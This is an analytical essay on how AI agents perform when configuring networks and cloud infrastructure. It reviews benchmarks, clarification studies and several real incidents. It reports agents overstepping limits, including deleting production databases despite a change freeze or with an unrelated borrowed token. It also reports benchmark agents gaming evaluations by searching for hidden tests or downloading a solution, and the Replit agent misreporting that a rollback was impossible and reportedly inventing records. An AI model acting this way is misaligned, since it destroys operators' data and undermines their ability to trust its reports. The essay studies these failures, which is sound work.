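Even after a wrong diagnosis, agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent, either by applying a familiar remedy for the symptom or by trying one thing after another. Clark and colleagues confirmed that the fault itself had gone in these cases, but they note that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a program that just keeps restarting things can clear the alert in eight of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. Frontier models scored below 50% on the related ITBench-AA, according to a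 result cited in *Incident-Arena* (2026).

These figures partly reflect the age of the models. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks included restoring power to a server, repairing a damaged storage array and removing a dead machine from a database cluster. Claude Code completed 36.1% of its attempts perfectly with Sonnet 4.6 and 77.8%, the best result in the study, with Fable 5, a later model.

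Across all 18 combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so the last figure is weak evidence about cleanup in general. A network repair could fail to last if, for example, the agent changed the running settings without saving them, so that the fault returned at the next restart. Some router operators admitted to the same oversight in the 2002 routing study.

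Gao and colleagues found that agents often stopped at the first visible sign of success. The scores may be slightly too high, because some agents searched for the hidden tests and one downloaded a published solution. The researchers kept those scores, but found no such behaviour in the recorded runs of Fable 5.

### What feedback can remove

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) offers the clearest measurement of what feedback corrects. It covers Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files describing their machines, networks and permissions. Each of the 186 tasks had three automatic checks in a fixed order. Validation tests whether the settings exist and have the right form, planning tests whether the parts refer to one another correctly, and a policy check tests whether the result is what the task's author wanted.

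GPT-5.4 passed all three checks at the first attempt in 62.4% of tasks, and the older GPT-4o in 41.4%. Jouini then gave GPT-4o access to documentation, which raised its result to 70.4%. Up to three retries with error messages raised it to 84.4%, and it reached 93.0% when the agent could also read the policies. The failures moved as follows:

| Outcome for GPT-4o with documentation | One attempt | With retries | With retries and the policy text |
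|---|---|---|---|
| Failed validation | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Failed planning | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Failed the policy check | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Passed | 131 | 157 | 173 |

With retries, policy failures rose from nine to 14, and from 16% to 48% of all failures. Feedback removed many errors in form and reference and so exposed policy failures that those errors had hidden, rather than turning one kind of error into another. More configurations passed the earlier checks, so 171 reached the policy check instead of 140, and the share that failed there rose only from 6.4% to 8.2%.

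Adding the policy text then eliminated most of those failures, because the task descriptions had left out some of the policies' requirements. The agent could not reliably meet a requirement it had never seen just by retrying. These failures therefore fall into the category of incomplete goals. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) describes a similar gap in earlier research. Feedback from real deployments made cloud code more likely to deploy, but the code still matched the user's intent and met security requirements far less often than it deployed.

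Even useful feedback may identify an error without showing how to fix it. In Jouini's study, a small model kept inventing settings that Terraform doesn't have. The error message flagged the setting as unexpected but didn't include the right one, and invented settings were still the model's most common failure after three retries.

(Older results for cloud code look much worse, but they are hard to use. GPT-4 scored 19.36% on the original version of this benchmark. When researchers later ran the benchmark's own reference answers, only 59% passed planning, as *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports, so a model could have failed with a perfect copy of the answer. Jouini corrected the faulty tests. On a separate set of 100 edits to existing cloud code, the best model that Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-InfraBench*, tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at 34%.)

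### What feedback does not reveal

People notice an unreachable machine as soon as they try to connect to it. A missing deny rule in an access list is harder to notice, because every connection that should work still does. To find the error, the agent has to test a connection that should fail, and it has to choose the right one. Missing deny rules were among the errors that remained in the Clos study after the verifier had run, along with inconsistent addresses and devices the agent had failed to configure.

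The hidden tests have the same weakness, because Liu and colleagues test for unwanted behaviour only where the goal explicitly prohibits it. An agent could pass every test and still leak routes to a neighbour, so 85.2% is an upper estimate of how often V4 Pro left the network entirely as it should be.

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, looked for side effects much more thoroughly. They put one to eight faults into each of 231 emulated configurations, for networks of 20 to 754 routers, and used a program that calculates where every router would send traffic. They derived an average of 12,700 facts from each healthy network, such as "router A can reach this block" or "router A cannot reach that one", and checked each proposed repair against all of that network's facts.

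The best model, GPT-5.2, repaired everything without breaking anything in 25.5% of cases. The models had to propose a repair in a single answer without testing it, so this figure is better evidence of the value of testing and revising than of how agents perform. The side effects are more relevant to agents, because an agent that tested only the connections in the complaint would miss new faults elsewhere, however many turns it had. GPT-5.2 corrected more violations than Claude 4.5 Opus but also caused more. New violations made up 8.6% of all old and new violations combined for GPT-5.2, compared with 3.5% for Claude. The two models ended with nearly the same share of complete repairs.

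Some errors stay hidden until a particular event exposes them. An unsaved setting works until the machine restarts, and the routing rule from 2002 that omitted a condition worked until a link failed. An agent can check for such errors by restarting a test machine or disconnecting a link, but doing this on a live network is risky.

### Results from live networks

Several large companies already use language models in network operations. Protogeros and colleagues describe ByteDance's NetAssistant, Alibaba's BiAn and Meta's Confucius as assistants that work with human operators. NetAssistant and BiAn focus on diagnosis, which is consistent with the gap Bilal and colleagues found in the evidence on agents that change settings.

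No published trial appears to have compared agents and human engineers making the same live changes. The benchmark studies here compare agents only with one another. The closest evidence is a report, cited by Clark and colleagues, that AI-generated code contains 1.7 times as many defects as code written by people. That figure is about program code, and it does not show how agents and people would compare on the same configuration task.

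Without a human baseline, we can't say whether 85% is good. Many of the tasks came from exercises designed to teach difficult features, and an engineer limited to 20 steps would fail some of them too. Routine changes on a familiar network should be easier for both agents and engineers. But production networks mix equipment from several makers and contain years of old settings, which most of these tests leave out.

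### How much configuration error remains

Given a clearly stated goal, the best agents in these studies leave something wrong or unfinished in roughly 15% to 22% of attempts. That is far too often for unattended work on a network like Rogers's or Facebook's, where one bad change can disconnect millions of people. But the rate is falling quickly, as the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 shows, and the strongest agents' finished work already contains almost none of the errors that the system reports immediately. The claim that agents remove configuration errors is well supported for invalid commands and broken references, and less well supported for changes that work when the agent tests them but also permit too much, break something elsewhere or fail after a restart.

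In the 2002 routing data, many of the incidents that disconnected someone happened because a person typed a similar address by mistake. Agents seem much less likely to mistype an address, but the agent that replaced the addresses in its task with its own scheme also configured the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that such agents fall back on familiar patterns from their training data. This error may be harder to notice than a typing error because the new addresses are consistent with one another and look deliberate. A simple program could still catch both errors by comparing the addresses in the proposed change with those in the ticket.

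## What goes wrong when the goal is incomplete

A program can check a proposed change against its ticket only on the points the ticket mentions, and tickets leave a lot out. Most agent benchmarks avoid this problem by setting clear goals, but operators rarely write requests that carefully. This supports the argument that agents move errors into the goal, because the more faithfully an agent follows its instructions, the more the remaining failures depend on what those instructions include and omit.

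### Why the position of a rule matters

A router reads an access list from the top and applies the first rule that matches a packet. Suppose that the office router already has these two rules:

```
permit tcp 10.20.8.0 0.0.0.255 host 10.1.5.40 eq 443
permit ip any any
```

The first rule lets visiting auditors, whose laptops have guest addresses beginning with 10.20.8, open the payroll server's web page on port 443. The second admits all other traffic. An operator now tells an agent to "block guest access to the payroll server", and the agent writes the right line:

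`deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 host 10.1.5.40`

This line overlaps both existing rules, so some packets match both the new line and an old one, and the order of the rules determines what happens to them. For example, an auditor's laptop at 10.20.8.15 might send a packet to port 443 on the payroll server. If the new line is at the top, the router reaches it first and drops the packet, but if the new line is in the middle, below the auditors' rule, the router admits the packet.

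| Position of the new line | Auditor's packet to port 443 | Other guests' packets to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Dropped | Dropped |
| Middle | Admitted | Dropped |
| Bottom | Admitted | Admitted |

The bottom position is a plain configuration error, since guests can still reach payroll. The choice between the top and the middle depends on whether the operator wants the instruction to apply to the auditors, which the operator didn't say. Read literally, the instruction covers them, because they use the guest network. But the operator may have forgotten them, in which case the top position follows the instruction but isn't what the operator wants.

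*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a prototype built to find such cases. GPT-4 writes the new rule, without access to the existing ones, and a short formal description of what the rule should do. The operator checks the description, and a program verifies that the rule matches it. Another program then places the rule in different positions and searches for an input that the resulting configurations treat differently. The operator chooses between the two results. In the office example, Clarify might show the auditor's packet, and the operator could decide whether the router should drop or admit it without reading the list.

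The program can place a new rule in a long list by asking only a few questions. Only the rules that overlap the new one matter, so the program can ask about the middle one, discard half of the possible positions and repeat. If the new rule overlaps *k* existing rules, it has *k* + 1 distinct positions, so ⌈log₂(*k* + 1)⌉ questions are enough, or five for 20 overlapping rules. The method assumes that some single position gives the operator the desired result, so it fails if the new rule should override an early rule but give way to a later one.

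Mondal and colleagues have described this search but not yet built it. Their prototype handles only routing policies and can insert a rule only at the top or the bottom. A tool with the same restriction could not offer the middle position in the office example. The result also depends on which of the many differing inputs the tool shows the operator. If it showed an ordinary guest's packet, the operator would naturally choose to drop it, the rule would go to the top, and the auditors would lose access without anyone having considered them.

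To find out how often rules overlap in practice, the researchers examined a large cloud provider's network and a university campus network:

| Rules examined | Number | With overlaps | With more than 20 overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access lists | 237 | 69 (29%) | 48 |
| Cloud routing policies | 800 | 140 (18%) | 3 |
| Campus access lists | 11,088 | 37.7% | 27% of those with overlaps |
| Campus routing policies | 169 | 2 (1%) | None reported |

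The figures for routing policies are upper limits, because the researchers did not check whether the overlapping rules had different effects. For the campus access lists, the share falls to 18.6% without pairs in which one rule covers everything the other does, such as a permit for one machine above a general deny. Pairs like that can still cause trouble, and the auditors' rule and the new line are one. The counts show where a misplaced rule could change the result, but not how often operators or agents misplace one.

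In a small test, GPT-4 wrote the rules for 14 routing policies on three routers and made no errors, but someone still had to answer 17 questions about where the rules should go. Mondal and colleagues call the work "only a toy demonstration", and they did not test it with working operators. Even so, it separates configuration errors from specification errors, because the instructions left decisions open even though the rules contained no errors.

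It also suggests that an agent turns a configuration error into a specification error only if it separates the settings from the person who knows what they are for. An operator who edits the list by hand sees the auditors' rule while choosing where to put the new one, so a bad choice is a configuration error. If the same operator instead gives an agent a one-sentence instruction that doesn't mention the auditors, the omission is a specification error. But a company whose operators already sent tickets to a technician had that gap before it had agents.

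### Requests that many designs would satisfy

Requests for cloud infrastructure often leave open much more than the order of two rules. Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, took 300 precise requests for Terraform configurations and had a language model rewrite them the way a customer might. One of the precise requests was for a policy that split users between two copies of a database. In the rewritten version, the customer complained that the database was slow in other regions and wanted faster reads worldwide. Copies of the database would help, but a cache near the users might help too. About 90% of the configurations the models generated passed Terraform's validation, whether or not they matched what the customer wanted.

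To narrow the options, a model drafts several designs, and a program compares their parts, connections and settings. The program then asks a yes-or-no question about a difference that divides the designs as evenly as possible. If five of ten designs include a certain part, the answer provides one bit of information. If nine do, it provides about 0.47 bits on average. With budgets of 10 or 15 questions, this method came closer to the intended design than the alternatives, which included letting the model write its own questions. The answers came from another language model that could consult the intended configuration, so the test didn't cover the common case of customers who don't know what they want.

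The method can also miss a requirement that every draft omits, because it relies on disagreement between drafts as a sign of ambiguity. If all ten drafts of the payroll rule block port 443 and ignore port 22, they agree with one another, and nobody gets a question about remote logins.

### Everything that must stay the same

Operators usually name one thing to change and say little about what must not change, such as other people's access, stored data, backups and costs. They want an outcome that meets both the stated goal and these unstated requirements. An agent that considers only the stated goal may stop at any outcome that meets it, even one that violates the unstated requirements.

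"Restore the service" is an incomplete goal. An agent could meet it by undoing a security fix, switching off a firewall or deleting the records that make a program crash. It could meet "Clear the alert" in even more ways, such as silencing the alert or raising the threshold that triggers it.

Some benchmarks have had the same weakness. The restart program that can clear alerts in ITBench contains no language model, so its success shows a fault in the test rather than a habit of agents. Clark and colleagues point out another loophole in ITBench and a similar benchmark, AIOpsLab. An agent can find and disable the programs that create the failures, because they run visibly alongside the system. In Clark and colleagues' own benchmark, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used a command that restarts services for 29% to 40% of their changes. Restarting is often the right repair, but those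 agents would do well on any test that rewards it.

*MicroRemed* (2025), another repair benchmark, includes a case in which an agent narrowed the goal by itself. The researchers overloaded one service's processor in a simulated train-ticket system. The agent wrote a script that increased the running copies of the service from one to three, then checked that there were three. The script's check would pass, but a separate test found that the problem remained. Nobody had asked for three copies. The agent had replaced the goal it was given with one that was easier to check, so the result was still a configuration error under the original instruction even though it met the agent's own goal.

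Repairs can also leave a weakness that has no symptoms. Clark and colleagues created some failures by combining a bad setting with a tight limit on memory or processing power. The limit caused no error messages, and agents almost never found it. They sometimes restored the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting, but a similar event could presumably cause another outage if the limit was still in place.

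A second model that reviews the evidence may not notice when the evidence fails to show success. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, gave two models 24 sets of evidence meant to show that a network change had achieved its goal. Each set contained one visible defect, such as an outdated reading or an observation contradicted by a later one. Both models accepted all 24. A simple program written to look for those defects rejected them all, but it could detect only the four kinds that the researchers had planted.

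Cloud infrastructure code may also deploy successfully without doing what the user wanted. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports that feedback made generated templates more likely to deploy, but only 25.2% matched the user's intent and only 8.4% passed security checks. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages are probably out of date.

Newer benchmarks have begun to test for what the goal leaves out. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) credits a repair only if the system stays healthy or, for a fault that showed no symptoms, if the component can be verified as correct after the repair. It also counts actions outside the affected part of the system. In its three test applications, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault, so clearing an alert was poor evidence that an agent had fixed the right one.

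### What a proof leaves open

Formal verification can prove that a configuration has a certain property for every possible packet, which testing cannot do. But someone has to choose the property. A program could correctly prove that no guest can reach the payroll server on port 443, even though guests can still reach it on port 22. It could also correctly prove that no guest can reach the server at all, and so approve the rule order that locks out the auditors.

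*you cant verify what you cant specify*, an essay on the network-verification site Netverify, explains why the right properties are hard to write down. An internet provider would begin with the obvious ones, such as every customer being reachable, but would then have to add rules for balancing traffic, limiting the cost of using other networks and keeping important customers on separate links. Engineers built up this behaviour over many years, and some of them have left. Most specification languages can't express requirements such as quick recovery after a failure, so tools that rely on those languages can't verify them.

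One response is to work backwards from the existing configuration. Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Config2Spec*, built a program that takes the settings of every router and a maximum number of failed links. It lists the policies that hold however those links fail, and covers four types:

- traffic from a router can reach a block of addresses
- traffic from a router cannot reach a block of addresses
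- traffic passes through a particular router on the way
- traffic spreads over at least two paths

The program samples combinations of failed links and discards every policy that fails in one of them. It then tries to prove the rest. For Internet2, an American research network with 10 routers and more than 90,000 lines of configuration, it found 3,962 policies that hold under any one link failure and 3,339 that hold under any three. Few people would write such a list by hand. One operator told Birkner and colleagues that a plan to adopt a monitoring tool had failed because the tool needed a specification.

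The list that *Config2Spec* produces can reveal a false belief about the system. In the paper's example network of five routers, a filter on one link stops router 5 from reaching a block of addresses, so an operator might conclude that router 5 is cut off from that block. But if either of two links fails, traffic takes a path without the filter and gets through. The isolation therefore holds in only six of the eight conditions with at most one failure, and *Config2Spec* leaves it off the list.

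The program recovers the network's actual behaviour, including its mistakes. Operators told the researchers that temporary fixes often stay in place long after the engineer responsible has left. If a forgotten rule gives guests access to payroll, a program of this kind would list that access as a policy, and an agent told to preserve every policy would keep it. *Config2Spec* also covers only where traffic goes. Birkner (2021) notes in an article of the same name that the program omits preferences about which exit traffic should use.

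The same article suggests that comparing the lists before and after a proposed change is a more promising use. With enough detail about addresses and ports, the comparison would show that a rule at the top removes the auditors' access. The operator could then judge one difference instead of writing thousands of policies. Someone would still have to decide which differences are intended, because every useful change produces some.

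Other researchers infer intentions from different evidence. *Automatic Inference of High-Level Network Intents by Mining Forwarding Patterns* (Kheradmand, 2020) uses the paths that traffic takes, and produces a set of possible intentions because several may fit the same paths. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* examines how much of the intended deployment can be inferred from an application's source files.

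### Why some gaps are unavoidable

Better templates and longer tickets would close some of these gaps, but there are theoretical reasons to expect others will always remain. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's goal with a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what should happen in every possible circumstance, which real contracts almost never do. For example, a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

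They find parallel reasons for gaps in contracts and in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. The same reasons apply to an operator's ticket:

| Gap in a contract | Gap in a reward function | Gap in a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | Designers don't foresee a side effect | Nobody remembers the auditors |
| Drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering costs too much | A full list of what must keep working takes longer than the change |
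| A court couldn't verify the term | No known technique can teach the behaviour | The router can't detect which machine holds the payroll |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | The operator expects to adjust the rule after the first complaint |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right behaviour for every possible input and output.

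Economists also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a company that judges its agents by how quickly alerts clear could get faster repairs but worse cleanup.

The theory shows that nobody can specify a complete goal, but people work from incomplete instructions every day, mostly without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

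### How a capable agent could fill the gaps

The example of the worker with the boxes also provides the best reply to the claim that errors move into the goal. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that robots would need new technical tools to consult human norms. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including manuals, outage reports and arguments between engineers. With a capable model, an operator doesn't need to write in the ticket that speeding up a database shouldn't involve deleting the data. In this respect the model is much closer to the worker than to the robot, so the operator can leave many terms implied.

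An agent can also inspect the system. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together don't determine the intended actions. By this definition, the same request can be incomplete for an agent that sees only the ticket and complete for one that can read the access list, past tickets and the staff calendar. An agent could read those records before every change, which a busy technician might not do, and notice that the auditors are due back on Monday.

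If the records don't settle the matter, the agent can ask. The operator can answer a good question in a few seconds, as the auditor's packet example suggests. Leaving a gap in the ticket until the agent asks may even be better than trying to write a complete one. Economists have found that parties sometimes do well to leave a contract incomplete and settle the details once they know more. Similarly, an operator who answers two questions about real packets may give better instructions than one who tries to imagine every packet in advance. If agents worked this way, specification errors could become rarer than they were with human technicians.

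An agent needs different sources to fill different gaps in its goal. It can infer from general knowledge what most operators want, but not what this one wants. The access list shows that auditors have access, but not whether someone should have removed that access last year. The agent has to ask about wishes that only the operator knows, and it has to recognise that it needs to ask.

### When models ask and when they guess

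Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained or a shared system. The system itself and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and agent software attempted all 2,208 instructions without human approval of individual steps:

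| Agent software and model | Did only what was intended | Changed the wrong thing or too much | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent neither made a change nor asked a question, for example because it only described a plan. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, so it did the most damage but also completed the most jobs correctly, and would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed jobs.

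The missing target mattered most. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were entirely correct. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" where several objects fitted, only 8.6% were. Part of this drop is expected, because an agent that guesses among several candidates will usually be wrong. The more telling result is that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest descriptions, compared with 70.9% when the target was named.

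The potential for damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems. An experienced operator would normally take more care before changing a production system. Ji and colleagues argue that training agents by rewarding finished tasks also encourages them to act, and they propose rewarding agents for asking when an instruction is unclear.

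Even when the instruction named the target exactly, agents did more than the job required in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. These failures had little to do with a missing target and may involve overreach as well as unclear wording. The models tested were small or inexpensive. Each run also ended if the agent asked a question, so the study can't show how well agents would have used an answer.

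Larger models have varied just as widely on office tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete tasks and a tool for asking the user, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. A late question about a report or a spreadsheet wastes some work, but on a live network the agent may already have made the change it should have asked about.

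Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. According to *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Models also tended to pack several questions into one. Across all models, the share of trials with too little clarification rose from 26% to 48% when the task failed.

An instruction to ask when in doubt may not solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks about ambiguous queries and answers clear ones. The other measures how much the user's reply *u* helps with a query *x* whose correct answer *a* the researchers know:

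log *P*(*a* | *x*, *u*) − log *P*(*a* | *x*)

A question counts as useful if the reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. For network changes, such training would need many examples that record what the operator really wanted, and outage reports seldom include that.

The agent software matters too. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex made asking easier. The form of the question may matter just as much. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that many people approve them without much thought. A question about whether the router should drop or admit the auditor's packet is harder to answer that way, because the user can't just say "yes".

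None of these studies gave the same incomplete instructions to human technicians. Someone who had worked in the office for years would probably ask about the auditors, but a contractor on the first day might put the rule at the top without asking. The figures show that agents often guess, but without that comparison we can't tell whether they guess more often than technicians do.

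## When an agent goes beyond its task

In several incidents since mid-2025, agents deleted live databases that, according to the people affected, nobody had asked them to touch. This differs from an agent being asked to delete something and deleting the wrong branch of code. Wrong settings and incomplete goals only partly explain the database deletions.

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what its operator authorised, even if its permissions allow the action. Permissions only determine which commands a system will accept from the agent's account. To judge whether an agent overreached, we need to know what the operator told it to do, what its permissions allowed, what it assumed about the system, and what it did, but public reports seldom include all four.

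### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, some of Amazon's cloud customers in mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. They said Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines and settings the service ran on.

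A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

Amazon responded that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The engineer was using a role, a set of permissions that an account can take on, which allowed more than expected. Amazon wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "not an AI autonomy issue", because Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon also stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

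The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon explained why the system accepted the change, and the newspaper's sources explained where the idea for it came from. If both are right, both causes were necessary, since a narrower role would have blocked the deletion and a less drastic repair would have done no harm even with the broad role.

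Amazon argues that any tool could have caused the interruption. This is right about permissions, since anyone using that role could have deleted the environment. The argument is weaker about the decision to delete it, because a script would have done so only if a programmer had written the deletion into it, and an engineer working by hand would have had to choose it.

The classification depends on details that neither side has published:

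| If this is what happened | Closest category |
|---|---|
| The role allowed more than Amazon meant it to | Configuration error, made by people before the agent started |
| The engineers expected a limited repair and Kiro deleted the environment anyway | Overreach |
| The engineers told Kiro to fix the problem by any means | Specification error, because the goal didn't require the service to stay up |
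| Kiro assumed that the environment was disposable or quick to rebuild | False belief about the system |

More than one row may apply. Amazon's account supports the first, and the newspaper's sources support the second or the third. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, which makes the choice harder. Perhaps someone had switched the requests off, or an engineer saw the proposed deletion and approved it, in which case the deletion was not overreach. Kiro's instructions and the record of approvals would settle the question. Amazon wrote an internal review of the event but has not released it.

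The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved in at least two outages within a few months, and three of them linked the earlier one to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The next day it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are compatible if Amazon was denying an effect on AWS services rather than the event itself, which its earlier comment had acknowledged.

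A similar dispute followed in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that a March 2026 briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) connects one retail outage with inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. That would be a false belief about the system rather than overreach, since a technician who trusted the same page could have made the same mistake.

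### A ban on changes at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes, and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

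This is the clearest case of overreach, because the agent did what its instructions prohibited. A more detailed specification could hardly have helped. The agent's permissions were also too broad. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on. He wrote that this "should never be possible", and the company began to separate development and production databases automatically.

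It is much less certain what the agent assumed about the database. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned nothing. It may have concluded that the database was already empty or broken. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an earlier action without a reliable record of what led to it, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause.

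The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. The Stack reported that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Had Lemkin believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent also invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage, but the claim that it meant to hide anything is an inference.

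### A borrowed token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's side. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and went wrong in four steps:

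1. It found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It set out to solve this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

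The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation needs the same caution as the one at Replit, although it fits the sequence of events better.

If the agent's guess had been right, PocketOS would have lost some test data, and Crane would probably not have written about it. The agent would still have overreached, because nobody had asked for a deletion and the token was for something else. That overreach led to the deletion, which was disastrous because the guess was wrong. Overreach is probably more common than it appears from incident reports, since harmless cases seldom make the news.

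Crane writes that the project had explicit safety rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user requests them. It doesn't mention storage volumes. The example shows that even a list of prohibitions can be incomplete, though few people would excuse a technician on those grounds.

Railway's own account is more favourable to the company. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's programming interface responded to the agent as it would have to a script with a valid token. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. It also recovered the data, but Crane did not yet know this when he published his post,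 about 30 hours after the deletion.

Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway responds that narrower ones existed, although its website didn't make the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because most of the narrower tokens Railway describes are restricted by where they work, such as a single project or environment, but not by which commands they can issue. A token limited to PocketOS's production environment might therefore have been able to delete the database there as well as change domains.

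### A shared mistake at DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, the AI agent Claude Code had deleted DataTalks.Club's online course platform while using Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files. Alexey Grigorev, who was in charge of the platform, was following the agent's work at the time. He published an account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under his newsletter name, alexeyondata.

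Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left this file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform for another website in the same setup, the file was missing, so Terraform began to build everything again as if nothing existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new machines and stopped it. He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.

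The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it could not finish the deletion one item at a time and that Terraform's `destroy` command would be "cleaner and simpler".

That command deletes whatever the current state file lists. With the first file, it would have deleted duplicates, but with the old file it deleted the production systems, including the database. Grigorev had read the agent's explanation, found it logical and let the command run. AWS restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that he could not see in his own account.

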